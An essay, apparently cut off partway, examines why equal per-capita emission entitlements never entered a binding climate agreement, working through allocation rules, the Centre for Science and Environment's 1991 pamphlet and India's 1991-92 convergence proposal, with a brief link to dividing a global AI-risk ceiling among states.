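# Why per-capita entitlements never entered a binding climate agreement, and what this suggests about limits on AI risk

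## What a per-capita entitlement is and what would make it binding

A per-capita entitlement is a state's right to emit greenhouse gases in an amount that depends on its population. Carbon dioxide from every country ends up in the same atmosphere, and for any chosen limit on warming, the world can emit only a limited further amount, which climate scientists call the carbon budget. If no country has a better claim to that budget than another, one obvious way to divide it is to give every person an equal share and have each government hold the shares of its own population.

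An equal share for each person is probably one of the simplest rules for dividing the atmosphere's limited room for emissions. Governments have proposed versions of this rule since 1991, when the Centre for Science and Environment, a research and campaigning group in Delhi, argued for it in a pamphlet. No binding climate treaty has adopted it. Shortly before COP30, the UN climate summit of November 2025, The India Forum's *Case Remains for 'Common but Differentiated Responsibility' in Climate Mitigation* (2025) still called for countries' duties to be based on their emissions per person.

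The climate record matters to anyone who would divide a global ceiling on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence among states by population, because governments would have to agree to the same kind of rule. They have had the longest time to do so in climate diplomacy.

### What counts as an entitlement

An entitlement is permission to emit up to a set amount. A state with an entitlement of 800 million tonnes a year may emit that much, and it could sell any unused part if the treaty allowed trading. Per-capita figures are common in climate policy, but most of them are not entitlements.

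A target obliges a state to hold its emissions to some level, but that level need not follow from a general rule for dividing total emissions among states. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets that, according to the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2025, required 37 industrialised states and the European Union to bring their emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. A target can be hard to distinguish from an entitlement, because a cap on emissions also permits a state to emit up to the cap. Governments fought over that reading between 1997 and 2001.

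A pledge is a figure that a state chooses for itself. The *Paris Agreement*, adopted under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), requires every state to submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, but sets no formula for its size. Pelz (2025) describes the change from Kyoto to Paris as a move from prescriptive, legally binding targets for developed countries to targets that all countries set for themselves.

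Thresholds and benchmarks are easier to confuse with entitlements, because both can use population directly. A threshold determines whether a country has a duty. For example, a treaty might exempt every country that emits less than two tonnes per person, but the exemption would not give those countries a share of a total.

A fairness benchmark is a standard for judging what a state does. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used one in *Neubauer*. The *Memo on Fair Share* (2023), from the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development (IGSD), summarises the case. An advisory council had calculated a German carbon budget of 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards by dividing a global budget by population, and the court observed that the government's plans would use up most of it by 2030. The court also noted that the German constitution contains no exact formula for dividing the global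 budget. Its use of the benchmark did not give Germany a right to 6.7 billion tonnes that other countries had to respect.

### Four rules in a world of two countries

In *Just Emissions*, Caney asks how the right to emit should be distributed. Equal shares are one answer. Grandfathering sets each state's allowance in proportion to what it already emits. Under historical responsibility, a state's duty grows with its past emissions. Capacity ties the duty to a state's ability to pay, usually measured by income. All of these have defenders, but few people who write about justice defend grandfathering. The IGSD memo cites a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, which notes that some scholars call grandfathering morally "perverse".

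An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the world consists of two countries, Arden and Belmar. Arden is rich and has 100 million people, who each emit 12 tonnes a year, or 1,200 million tonnes in total. Belmar is poor and has 400 million people, who each emit 2 tonnes a year, or 800 million tonnes in total. Arden produced 36 billion tonnes of the world's past emissions and Belmar 4 billion. Arden's yearly income is $4 trillion and Belmar's is $1 trillion. The two governments agree to cut the world total from 2,000 million tonnes a year to 1,000 million, and must divide the remaining emissions between them.

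| Rule | Working | Arden's allowance (million tonnes a year) | Belmar's allowance (million tonnes a year) | Tonnes per person (Arden / Belmar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | Arden has 20% of the people and gets 20% of the ceiling | 200 | 800 | 2 / 2 |
| Grandfathering | Arden has 60% of current emissions and gets 60% of the ceiling | 600 | 400 | 6 / 1 |
| Historical responsibility | Arden has 90% of past emissions and makes 90% of the cut | 300 | 700 | 3 / 1.75 |
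| Capacity | Arden has 80% of the income and makes 80% of the cut | 400 | 600 | 4 / 1.5 |

Arden's allowance is three times as large under grandfathering as under equal shares. Belmar can keep its emissions at their current level under equal shares but has to halve them under grandfathering, even though they are already low.

Arden loses more under equal shares than under historical responsibility because the historical and capacity rows divide up the *cut*. A cut starts from present emissions, so Arden keeps some of the advantage it starts with. History can be applied to the whole budget instead. If the ceiling stays in place for 40 years, the world will emit another 40 billion tonnes on top of the 40 billion already in the air. Arden's fifth of that 80 billion is 16 billion tonnes, and it has already used 36 billion. Its remaining entitlement is minus 20 billion, while Belmar's is plus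 60 billion. Researchers call this version equal cumulative emissions per person, and the IGSD memo classes it as a combination of equality and responsibility.

The capacity rule is just as sensitive to its details. If it exempts the first $2,500 of each person's income because people need that much to live on, Belmar has no capacity. Arden then makes the entire cut, and the allowances are 200 and 800, the same as under equal shares.

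If countries can trade allowances, the choice of rule mostly determines who pays whom, not where emissions are physically cut. Suppose allowances trade at $50 a tonne and the cheapest arrangement is for Arden to emit 600 million tonnes and Belmar 400 million. Under grandfathering, neither country pays the other. Under equal shares, Arden has to buy 400 million tonnes of allowances from Belmar every year for $20 billion, which is half a per cent of Arden's income and 2 per cent of Belmar's.

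Real figures diverge in the same way. The IGSD memo gives the United States a population-based budget of 17,700 million tonnes from 2018 onwards. It also cites the Climate Action Tracker, a scientific project that gives equal weight to several families of fairness rules and estimates the fair American emissions level for 2050 at about minus 4,600 million tonnes a year. A country could reach a negative level like that only by removing carbon dioxide from the air or paying for cuts elsewhere.

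### How a rule would become binding

A rule is binding when it creates a legal duty for the states that ratify it. In the UN climate process, the Conference of the Parties, the yearly meeting of the states that have joined the convention, first adopts a text by consensus.

Parties to the UN climate convention decide by consensus because they never agreed on a voting rule. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traces this to the first conference, in 1995, which was supposed to adopt rules of procedure. The draft contained an ordinary UN voting rule, with a two-thirds majority as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters, advised by lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel industry, held out for consensus on matters of substance, and donor countries wanted consensus at least on money. The dispute was never resolved. The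 UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) shows the voting rule in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. One of the bracketed options would have let three-quarters of the parties adopt a new protocol. The conference applies all the draft rules except this one.

Consensus has no official definition in the UN climate talks. Depledge explains that people generally take it to mean that no state objects, but chairs have sometimes gone ahead despite objections. The chair overruled Bolivia's objection to the Cancún Agreements in 2010, and another chair ignored Russia two years later. But in Copenhagen in 2009, objections from six countries prevented adoption. An overruled state can still refuse to ratify, so a chair gains little by overruling a state that a new duty is meant to bind.

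Article 15 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) allows a three-quarters majority to amend the convention when all efforts at consensus have failed. Roughly 155 of the 197 parties, just over three-quarters, are outside Annex I, the convention's list of industrialised states. Developing countries could therefore, if they all agreed, vote a per-capita article into the convention against the wishes of every rich country. But the amendment would take effect only after three-quarters of the parties had formally accepted it, and then only for those parties. The United States could decline and continue to set its own allowance.

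A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, each under its own domestic procedures. Treaties also set a minimum level of participation before they take effect. The 1992 convention needed 50 ratifications. The Paris Agreement needed 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of global emissions, and a per-capita treaty with the same condition could not take effect if states with more than 45 per cent of emissions refused to join. Neither the convention nor the Paris Agreement permits reservations, so a government cannot join and exempt itself from an article it dislikes. However, any party to the 1992 convention can withdraw on a year's notice after three years as a party.

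Even within a ratified treaty, provisions differ in legal force. The strongest are operative articles (the numbered provisions after the preamble) that use the word "shall". The Court relied partly on that word when it found that the convention's basic commitments, such as the duty to publish national inventories of emissions, are legally binding. It read the Paris Agreement's duty to prepare and maintain pledges in the same way. Other operative articles are softer. In the Paris Agreement, developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with emission targets for their whole economies. The agreement also "will be implemented to reflect equity", which the Court read as creating an expectation.

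Equity has been in the convention's operative text since 1992. Article 3 asks states to protect the climate "on the basis of equity" and in line with their common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle that all states must act but not all to the same degree. This wording does not establish a per-capita rule, because the Court held that such principles guide the reading of other duties and create none of their own. The Court's open-ended list of what differentiation should take into account includes past and present emissions, capabilities and national circumstances, but not population.

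Galvao Ferreira, in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities*, finds that no climate agreement has listed the criteria for a fair share, although states refer to emissions per person in negotiations, along with total emissions, financial means and stage of development. Since 2018 governments have had to explain why they consider their Paris pledges fair, but no body is responsible for checking whether the pledges are fair.

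The 1992 convention mentions emissions per person only in its preamble, which carries less weight than any article. There the parties note that per-capita emissions in developing countries "are still relatively low", which is a statement of fact and gives nobody an allowance. International law treats a preamble as part of the context for interpreting the articles, but lawyers disagree about how much legal effect it can have. *Preambles in Treaty Interpretation* recounts an argument among American senators over an arms treaty. Some feared that its preamble would oblige the United States to limit its missile defences. John Kerry, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said that "the preamble is not legally binding", and others on his side went further and held that no preamble can create a legal duty. Whichever view is right, reading "relatively low" as a division of the atmosphere by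 population would go well beyond the text.

The legal status of the decisions that the conference adopts each year is less clear. According to the Court, such a decision can bind states where the treaty provides for that, as when the Paris Agreement requires pledges to contain the information that certain decisions prescribe. A decision can also record the parties' agreement on what the treaty means. The Paris Agreement calls for holding warming "well below 2 °C" and pursuing efforts towards 1.5 °C, and the Court concluded from decisions taken in 2021 and 2023 that 1.5 °C had become the parties' primary goal. In principle, governments could adopt a per-capita reading of "equity" in the same way, without a new treaty. But they would again need consensus, and the reading would apply to an agreement under which each state still writes its own pledge.

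A per-capita entitlement that bound the large emitters would thus need an operative article with a population formula in it, in mandatory words, and ratification by those same emitters. The texts in which governments could have put one, or prepared the ground for one, date from:

- 9 May 1992: Framework Convention on Climate Change
- 11 December 1997: Kyoto Protocol
- 10 November 2001: Marrakesh Accords
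- December 2009: Copenhagen Accord
- 12 December 2015: Paris Agreement

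## The Centre for Science and Environment's 1991 case for equal shares

In January 1991, sixteen months before governments adopted the first of those texts, Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment published a pamphlet attacking statistics from the World Resources Institute (WRI), a private research group in Washington. In a report prepared with two UN agencies, WRI had ranked countries by how much they added each year to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The United States came first, but China was fourth and India fifth. WRI's president, James Gustave Speth, concluded that industrial and developing countries would have to start cutting emissions together.

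Agarwal and Narain (1991) called this "environmental colonialism" in *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. Governments were preparing to negotiate a climate convention, and the two expected American officials to use the figures to justify not paying for ecological damage. They were also angry that India's own environment ministry had let the report pass without comment, though India later proposed a per-capita ceiling in the negotiations.

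Some of their complaints were about WRI's data. WRI had taken Brazil's forest loss in 1987, 8 million hectares, as the average for the whole decade. Landowners cleared an unusual amount that year because it was the last year they could claim a tax credit for it, and a Brazilian survey covering ten years put the average at 1.7 million hectares. For India, WRI assumed a loss of 1.5 million hectares a year, while the Forest Survey of India had found 47,500. Agarwal and Narain allowed that the official Indian number might be too low, but not by enough to justify WRI's. WRI's methane estimates for Asian rice fields came from measurements in Italy.

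The Centre still used WRI's emission figures, so the two rankings differ only because the organisations credited countries differently for the gases that nature absorbs.

### Two ways to divide the sinks

By WRI's figures, human activity released about 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the late 1980s, but the amount in the atmosphere rose by only 13,600 million. Oceans, forests and soils, which scientists call sinks, absorbed the other 17,500 million. People also released 255 million tonnes of methane a year, of which 212 million disappeared, mostly through chemical reactions in the lower atmosphere.

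WRI took the amount that stayed in the air and divided it among countries in proportion to their emissions. A country that released 12 per cent of the world's methane was responsible for 12 per cent of the increase. This looks like plain bookkeeping, but it also divides up the sinks. If a country emits *e* out of a world total *E*, and the sinks absorb *S*, then WRI charged it with:

(*e*/*E*) × (*E* − *S*) = *e* − (*e*/*E*) × *S*

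The right-hand side is the country's emissions minus its share of the sinks, which is set equal to its share of world emissions. In effect, WRI grandfathered the sinks, giving the biggest emitters the biggest deductions. By Agarwal and Narain's count, it let the United States use 2,519 million tonnes of the absorbed carbon dioxide and India 604 million, although India had 3.4 times as many people. Jodha (1992), in *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, summed up WRI's conclusions with a Gujarati proverb: "What is mine is mine and what is yours is ours."

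Agarwal and Narain replaced the country's share of emissions with its share of population, *p*/*P*:

*e* − (*p*/*P*) × *S*

The change matters most for countries with low emissions. Under WRI's formula every tonne counts against a country, so the Maldives would bear some blame for global warming if it released a single tonne of carbon. A country bears no blame under the population formula if it stays within its share.

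### The five steps, worked for India and the United States

The pamphlet's figures are in tonnes of carbon. One tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the 17,500 million tonnes that the sinks absorbed become roughly 4,800 million. Agarwal and Narain then went through five steps:

1. They divided the carbon dioxide and methane sinks among countries by population. A country's part was its "permissible" emissions. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, have no natural sink, so no country got an allowance for them.
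2. They compared each country's actual emissions with its allowance. Some countries had an excess and others had room to spare.
3. They passed the spare room to the countries with an excess, in proportion to those countries' populations.
4. They subtracted what each country received from its excess, which left its net emissions.
5. They added up the net carbon dioxide, the net methane and all of the country's CFCs.

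For carbon dioxide, the allowance came to about 0.9 tonnes of carbon for every person in the world. The average American emitted 4.9 tonnes and the average Indian 0.35. The results for the two countries, in million tonnes of carbon or the equivalent, were:

| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 4.73% | 16.18% |
| Carbon dioxide allowance | 227 | 777 |
| Actual carbon dioxide emissions | 1,228 | 295 |
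| Difference | 1,001 over | 482 under |
| Spare room received or given up | 192 received | 482 given up |
| Net carbon dioxide | 809 | 0 |
| Net methane | 373 | 0 |
| CFCs | 350 | 0.7 |
| **Total, Centre's method** | **1,532** | **0.7** |
| **Total, WRI's method** | **1,000** | **230** |

The third step reduced the American total by 420 million tonnes by giving the United States part of other countries' unused shares. Before that, the country was 1,001 million tonnes over its carbon dioxide allowance and 601 million over its methane allowance, and including CFCs brought its total excess to 1,952 million. France was 43 million tonnes over its carbon dioxide allowance and received enough to cover the entire excess.

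It may seem odd that campaigners for the developing world gave India's unused share to the United States. But the sinks had really absorbed that carbon, and Agarwal and Narain wanted their national totals to add up to the amount that stayed in the air. They also thought that countries like India should be paid for the room they left. (Anyone who checks their arithmetic should know that one appendix adds the 192 million tonnes to the American excess instead of subtracting it. The final total uses the correct figure.)

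The industrialised countries' share of global net emissions was 53 per cent under WRI's method and 67 per cent under the Centre's. It rose to nearly 79 per cent when Agarwal and Narain used the ten-year average for Brazil's forest loss.

Some developing countries fared worse under the change. With WRI's deforestation figures unchanged, Brazil's total rose from 610 million tonnes to 1,017 million. Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire and Laos had not been in WRI's top fifteen, but they entered the Centre's because they were clearing forest quickly relative to their populations.

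In the pamphlet's most striking comparison, Agarwal and Narain wrote that one American was equal to 8,150 Indians in net emissions. India's net figure is nearly zero because emissions below the allowance count as zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can produce almost any ratio. If one counts all of each country's emissions, using the same tables, the average American was responsible for about nine times as much as the average Indian.

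### Survival emissions, luxury emissions and permits

Agarwal and Narain also objected to treating all emissions alike. They asked whether anyone could fairly equate the carbon dioxide from large cars in Europe and North America with the methane from subsistence farmers' rice fields and draught cattle in West Bengal or Thailand. They called the farmers' emissions "survival emissions" and the motorists' "luxury emissions". Poor people cannot give up survival emissions without losing food or a livelihood. Zhao Songqiao, a Chinese geographer who commented on the dispute alongside Jodha, thought "environmental colonialism" too strong a term, but he accepted this distinction and said governments should not restrict survival emissions at all.

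The distinction became well known, but the five steps don't use it. A tonne of methane counts the same whether it comes from a paddy field or a leaking gas pipeline. In the pamphlet's tables, for example, Bangladesh is about 29 million tonnes over its methane allowance, and nearly three-quarters of its methane comes from wet rice, so under an equal-shares rule some of the poorest farmers in the world were emitting too much.

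*Sharing the emission budget* derives the survival and luxury rule from one idea of fairness, sufficiency (the view that everyone should have enough), and equal per-capita shares from another, equality. A government could combine the two rules by exempting survival emissions and dividing the rest of the budget by population, but it would then need to decide which emissions people need to survive. Negotiators can avoid that argument by using equal shares alone.

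To turn the calculation into policy, Agarwal and Narain proposed tradable permits. Each country would receive permits in proportion to its population, and the total would equal what the sinks can absorb. Countries could sell spare permits at a fixed price, and the pair suggested $15 per tonne of carbon. A country that emitted more than its own and its purchased permits allowed would pay a fine of $25 per tonne into a fund for cleaner technology and for countries harmed by climate change. (The pamphlet sometimes gives these prices per thousand tonnes, but its totals are consistent only with prices per tonne.) Under this scheme, the United States would have owed about $45 billion a year, including fines.

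They wanted sales and fines to give India a reason to keep its emissions low, since it could sell each tonne it avoided, and the United States a reason to cut. India Environment Portal's *Sharing the air* (1998), which restates the Centre's position, adds that if governments expect future limits to be percentage cuts from some base year, a developing country benefits from polluting more until that year, because it will then start from a higher base. An allowance based on population gives no such incentive, because burning more coal does not enlarge it.

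Harold Brookfield, an Australian critic whose comments appeared with Jodha's, read the pamphlet as a licence for poor countries to pollute. He compared it to letting burglars go free until the police had caught every corporate fraudster. His reading has some basis, because Agarwal and Narain wrote that India could double its carbon dioxide emissions without threatening the climate. But their permit scheme set a ceiling for everyone. China emitted 596 million tonnes against an allowance of 1,034 million, so doubling its emissions, which was what worried Brookfield most, would have put it over its limit.

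### Whether the sinks belong to everyone

Agarwal and Narain gave the moral argument only a few lines. They wrote that human beings "ought to be valued equally" and that the sinks are a global common, which people should share equally. Written out in full, the argument goes something like this:

- Emitting greenhouse gases uses up part of the earth's limited capacity to absorb them.
- Nobody made that capacity, and it belongs to everyone in common.
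- Nobody has a stronger claim to it than anybody else.
- When nobody has a stronger claim to something, everybody should get an equal share of it.
- Each government should hold the shares of its own population.

The philosopher Megan Blomfield became interested in equal shares because people so often defend them with very little argument. In *Sharing the world's natural resources* (University of Bristol), she objects to treating the Earth's whole capacity to absorb carbon dioxide as a commons. Oceans, soils and plants absorb the gas, not the atmosphere that many defenders of equal shares talk about dividing up. No state owns the atmosphere, but most soils and plants are inside some state's borders. Brazil could argue that the Amazon entitles it to a larger allowance than its population alone would, and Blomfield thinks international law would probably support the claim. Brazil also gives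 up other uses of the land when it leaves the forest standing, so it is not obvious why everyone should share the benefit equally.

Agarwal and Narain had partly anticipated this. They wrote that the ideal method would credit each nation with its own forests, vegetation and soils, and share out only the oceans and the lower atmosphere. They did not attempt it, and scientists at the time knew too little about how much carbon the land absorbed. So Agarwal and Narain shared out everything, including the land, by population.

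The shortcut affects their results. Agarwal and Narain cite an estimate that the oceans took up 1,200 to 2,800 million tonnes of carbon a year. If countries shared only that, India's 16.2 per cent would be 194 to 453 million tonnes, before any credit for its own land. WRI put India's emissions at 295 million tonnes, nearly half of which came from a deforestation estimate that Agarwal and Narain disputed. India could therefore still have been within its limits, but nobody could have said confidently that it had room to double its emissions.

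One of the two main replies to Blomfield's objection comes from cosmopolitans, who think that justice requires treating people equally wherever they are born. They deny that Brazilians deserve a larger allowance because they happen to live near a rainforest. Blomfield points out that this reply has implications its supporters may not want. If location gives no claim to a forest's absorbing capacity, it is hard to see why it should give Britain a claim to the gas under its soil or Iceland a claim to its geothermal heat.

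The other reply accepts that a forest can belong to the people who live in and maintain it, but denies that their claim covers every service the forest provides. Logging the forest or driving them out would violate their claim. It is much less clear that anyone wrongs them when their trees absorb carbon from a foreign power station. Conservation would still cost Brazil money, but other countries could pay for it directly without changing how they divide the right to emit. I think this is the better reply for defenders of equal shares because it does not commit them to redistributing all the world's oil and gas.

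Brookfield objected more bluntly that a country's population has nothing to do with the sinks. He was right physically, but current emissions, which WRI had used, do not create sinks either. Daniel Théry, a French researcher in the same exchange, answered that anyone who uses an index to allocate responsibility among countries cannot ignore their populations.

### Past use

The premise that nobody has a stronger claim ignores past emissions. The five steps use only a single year's emissions, so a country that had emitted heavily for a century got the same allowance per person as one that had barely started.

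Agarwal and Narain knew of a way to count past emissions. They describe a study for the Dutch government by the International Project for Sustainable Energy Paths, which set a carbon budget of 300 billion tonnes from the mid-1980s to 2100 and divided it by population. At their 1986 rate of emissions, the industrialised countries would use up their share by 1999. When the study started the count in 1950, they had already used it up by 1986 and should have stopped emitting at once. Developing countries could continue at their 1986 rate until 2169, or until 2241 if the count started in 1950.

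The descendants of people who emitted in 1950 did nothing wrong, but they inherited factories, roads and savings that cheap fossil fuel helped to build. One can ask them to give up part of that benefit without blaming them for how it arose. This is a reply to some people's objection that the emitters did not know about the damage and that many of them are dead.

McLaughlin, in *Global egalitarianism and climate change*, argues that equal shares can express an account of historical responsibility, the "Fair Share View". This is plausible, since a country can have taken too much only if there was a limit to what it was entitled to take. If so, past overuse is a reason to apply equal shares over a longer period rather than abandon them.

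### Whether emissions are the right thing to equalise

Even if the sinks belong to everyone and nobody has a special claim to them, it does not follow that everyone should get an equal share. People who own a well in common might give more water to a household with a sick child. *Natural Resources and the Demands of Equality* similarly notes that hardly anyone wants to divide natural resources themselves equally by weight or volume. Egalitarians usually want people to have equal shares of the *benefits*, and emitting a tonne of carbon benefits some people much more than others.

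Caney extends this objection to any approach that treats emissions in isolation. Someone who cares about equality presumably cares about how people's lives go overall, including their health, income and opportunities. Giving equal emission permits to a rich person in a mild climate and a poor person in a cold one does little to make their lives more equal. For example, the pamphlet's own tables show that Mongolia emitted nearly three times its methane allowance. Almost all of that methane came from livestock, and Mongolian herders could not easily have switched to another livelihood.

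Trading helps with some of this, since Canada can buy permits from India to cover the emissions from heating its houses. But trading works best for countries with more money than Mongolia had.

Defenders of equal shares can also say that climate negotiators have no power to equalise health or income. They do have a carbon budget to divide, and a rule for dividing it may be useful even if an otherwise fair world would not need one. This seems right, but it makes equal shares a reasonable working rule more than a demand of justice, and negotiators would have to weigh it against others, such as one based on capacity.

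Another worry is that countries would gain unequally from a treaty. Some would suffer far more from warming and so gain more from preventing it, and the cost of cutting emissions also varies between countries. Equal permits therefore do not mean equal burdens. But if countries paid according to what they stood to gain, the Maldives would pay heavily to prevent flooding that other countries had caused.

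### Governments as holders of the shares

The argument is based on individuals' equal shares, but governments would receive the permits. *Close Examination of the Principle of Global Per-Capita Allocation* (2013) describes a global trading system in which countries receive permits and then give or sell them to firms, which use them or sell them on. A poor farmer never holds a permit, and whether the farmer sees any of the money depends on the government.

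Agarwal and Narain had little faith in their own government. In the same pamphlet, they call it "the biggest and the worst land and water owner in the country" and ask for power to pass to village institutions. Yet their scheme would have sent India's permit revenue to that government. A treaty could require states to spend such money on their poorest citizens, but other governments would then have to check how they spent it, and Agarwal and Narain were hostile to rich countries attaching such conditions.

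Population is also a poor guide to poverty, since some rich countries are populous and some poor ones are small. Laos had 4.1 million people and, on WRI's deforestation estimates, very high emissions per person. It would owe nearly $2 billion a year under the pamphlet's fine. Agarwal and Narain listed only industrialised and oil-rich states in their table of payers, so they can hardly have wanted this result, but they wrote no exemption into the scheme. A fund for the poor or an income threshold would reach poor people more directly than equal shares do, so the case for equal shares has to rest on the claim that people are entitled to them whether or not they are poor.

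The last objection is that governments would gain by having more people. Brookfield noticed that developing countries' allowances would grow with their populations. But the incentive is weak. At the pamphlet's prices, India would have earned about $10 per person per year, so a larger population would have raised its total revenue but not its revenue per person. No sensible government would encourage births for an extra $10 a year each. Negotiators could remove the incentive by fixing the shares according to population in a single base year, but this would disadvantage countries with growing populations, because each person's share would shrink every year.

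## India's proposed per-capita ceiling and the 1992 climate convention

Governments began negotiating the climate convention in Washington in February 1991, a month after Agarwal and Narain published their pamphlet. Rajan (1994) drew on interviews and confidential Indian papers for an Oxford thesis, *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues*, and found that officials in India's environment ministry had already thought of equal emissions per person. The pamphlet encouraged the government to turn the idea into a proposal.

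India was in a weak position to make demands that year. By June its foreign exchange reserves covered about two weeks of imports, and it had borrowed from the International Monetary Fund. Its negotiators worried that rich countries would attach climate conditions to loans and aid.

### One ceiling, reached at different times

On 19 June 1991, at the second session of the talks in Geneva, the diplomat Chandrasekhar Dasgupta introduced a complete Indian draft of the convention. Raghavan's report of the speech in the magazine *Third World Resurgence* quotes him as blaming global warming on "excessive levels of per capita emissions" rather than on emissions as such. Under India's proposal, rich countries' emissions per person would fall and poor countries' would rise until the two met at a common ceiling, which no state could exceed. Dasgupta said that developing countries "will have to accept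 obligations as soon as" they reached it.

He called this responsibility "common but differentiated, inter alia, in respect of time". The first part of that phrase was new to climate diplomacy. Rajan traces it to the 1990 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and then to a ministerial conference in Geneva that November. Developing countries wanted the ministers to declare that industrialised countries bore the "main responsibility" for cutting emissions, because they had produced most of them. The industrialised countries refused, partly because such an admission could have made them liable for damage. Margaret Thatcher, then Britain's prime minister, also argued that there was little point in cutting emissions in one part of the world if they rose in another. The ministers settled on "common but differentiated responsibility", which let everyone agree that duties would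 differ without agreeing why or by how much. Dasgupta's ceiling would have filled that gap by giving every state the same duty and using its emissions per person to determine when the duty began.

India's draft was less exact than the speech. Its wording appears in the *Compilation of Possible Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1991), which the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, the body drafting the convention, put together from governments' papers. The parties would work towards stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere under an equitable formula, which would require national carbon dioxide emissions to "converge at a common per capita level". The formula would also take account of each state's emissions during the twentieth century, though India did not explain how. Developed countries would hold their emissions at 1990 levels by 2000 and cut them by 2005,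 with options of 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. The draft said developing countries "may" consider measures of their own if developed countries paid the full extra cost.

None of these commitments obliged a developing country to stop at the ceiling. That duty was in Dasgupta's speech, so a rich country reading only the draft could fairly have concluded that India was offering nothing firm in return. The commitments also left out the tradable permits that the Centre wanted, so a country below the ceiling could not have sold its unused allowance.

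India also left the height of the ceiling to future scientific findings, but France had already suggested a number.

### Who supported it, and how firmly

France had circulated a paper at the first session, four months before India's, proposing that national emissions converge at 0.35 tonnes of carbon per person by 2030. France expected this to cut the global total by more than half. Rajan's figures for 1989 put emissions per person at 5.34 tonnes in the United States, 2.72 in Britain and 0.21 in India. American emissions per person would have had to fall by 93 per cent and British ones by 87 per cent, while India's could have risen by two-thirds, but at 4 per cent growth a year India's would have reached the French level in about thirteen years.

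France had a practical reason to prefer this kind of target. It had cut its carbon dioxide emissions by nearly 30 per cent since 1980, and equal percentage cuts from a recent year would have given it no credit for that. It offered to keep its emissions below two tonnes per person by 2000 if other large industrialised countries did something similar. But according to Raghavan, its delegate in Geneva expressed only "objective sympathy" for India's ceilings and added that governments could take income per person into account as well. France also wanted to consider each state's total emissions, which would have counted against India and China.

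China's delegate, Sun Lin, said the Indian document largely reflected a view many developing countries shared. Rajan counts China among the supporters of convergence, so Sun probably meant it. But China had submitted its own list of general obligations, which did not mention emissions per person.

Robert Van Lierop of Vanuatu gave the Indian paper "broad support" on behalf of 34 small island countries, then spoke about the damage they expected and the help they needed. His support is weak evidence that the islands wanted a per-capita ceiling. *The 1991 Proposal on Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1991), issued two weeks earlier by the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), called for immediate action based on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not wait for scientific certainty. The islands wanted every state to accept commitments, but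 Dasgupta had told the same meeting that developing countries could have no legal responsibility to act, at least in the near future.

Most developed countries rejected the Indian draft as extreme. According to Rajan, they objected both to exempting developing countries and to bringing every state to a common level. Developing countries were divided. Saudi Arabia strongly opposed convergence, while Brazil, Malaysia and Mexico would not commit themselves.

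The reasons for these positions are harder to establish. Rajan attributes Saudi Arabia's position to its small population and its high emissions from producing and burning oil, which would have meant drastic cuts under a common ceiling. He infers this from Saudi interests, though the inference is easy to accept. He gives no separate reasons for Brazil, Malaysia or Mexico. Brazil and some other Latin American countries said they were ready to accept obligations of some kind, so they were not simply avoiding them. My guess is that Brazil may have noticed that the Centre's method made its emissions from deforestation look worse.

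The official record is of little help because the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee (1991) reported that 45 states spoke about the convention's principles at the third session, in Nairobi that September, but not what any of them said.

### How the ceiling disappeared

Indian officials had prepared a fallback position by August 1991. If the European Community and the United States agreed on a weak convention, India could relax its demand for large emissions cuts in rich countries, as long as nobody imposed unfair obligations on India. A committee of senior civil servants approved the position and told the delegation to avoid becoming isolated.

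India still argued for convergence in Nairobi, and its cabinet endorsed per-capita equity on 3 December. At the fourth session later that month, the developing countries finally came close to a common position. They agreed on nearly everything India had asked for, including that rich countries bore the main responsibility and that poor ones should receive new money. Per-capita equity was the only major Indian demand they did not adopt as a group. Rajan attributes the scepticism about it mainly to oil producers and rapidly industrialising economies, and reports that India dropped the idea after the session.

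The per-capita wording stayed in the negotiating text slightly longer than India supported it. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Consolidated Working Document* (1991), dated 19 December, included one principle that everyone has "an equal right to the atmosphere lying outside national jurisdiction" and another that aimed at convergence "at a common per capita level". Neither phrase was in square brackets, but this did not mean that governments had accepted them, because the secretariat was only recording where the negotiations stood. A similar sentence in the article on the convention's objective was bracketed. By 11 February 1992, the committee's *Technical Review of the Consolidated Working Document* (1992) listed the paragraph on convergence as a "possible alternative".

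Rajan does not say who removed the last of these phrases. By the spring, the main dispute was over American opposition to any dated emissions target. The committee's chairman, Jean Ripert of France, wrote a compromise text for the final session, which opened on 30 April. He privately told delegates that the text's weak emission commitments were not negotiable, since the United States would accept nothing stronger. About 25 states then negotiated over the text, and most of the others saw the result only hours before its adoption.

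India fought for changes to the chairman's text, but the per-capita ceiling was not among them. Its government was prepared to stay out of the convention if China did the same, but China showed no interest. The delegation instead lobbied successfully to stop other governments from reviewing developing countries' policies one by one, and to have rich countries pay the "agreed full incremental costs" of poor countries' measures. Dasgupta reported to his government that the outcome was "entirely satisfactory from our point of view".

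This is less surprising given that, according to Rajan, India had aimed since April 1990 to avoid binding commitments and to obtain assistance on good terms. A ceiling far above India's emissions would have served the first aim for some years. The convention served it immediately, because it made developing countries' actions depend on the money and technology they received.

The United States opposed emissions targets in general and would not even promise to hold emissions steady, so its resistance to the ceiling in 1992 is weak evidence of how it would have treated a per-capita rule in a treaty it otherwise wanted. The other industrialised countries are better evidence, because nearly all of them had already agreed to stabilise their emissions at 1990 levels by 2000, and most still rejected a common level of emissions per person.

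### The words that survived

Negotiators kept some of the vocabulary of the December draft and removed the parts that could have determined a state's allowance.

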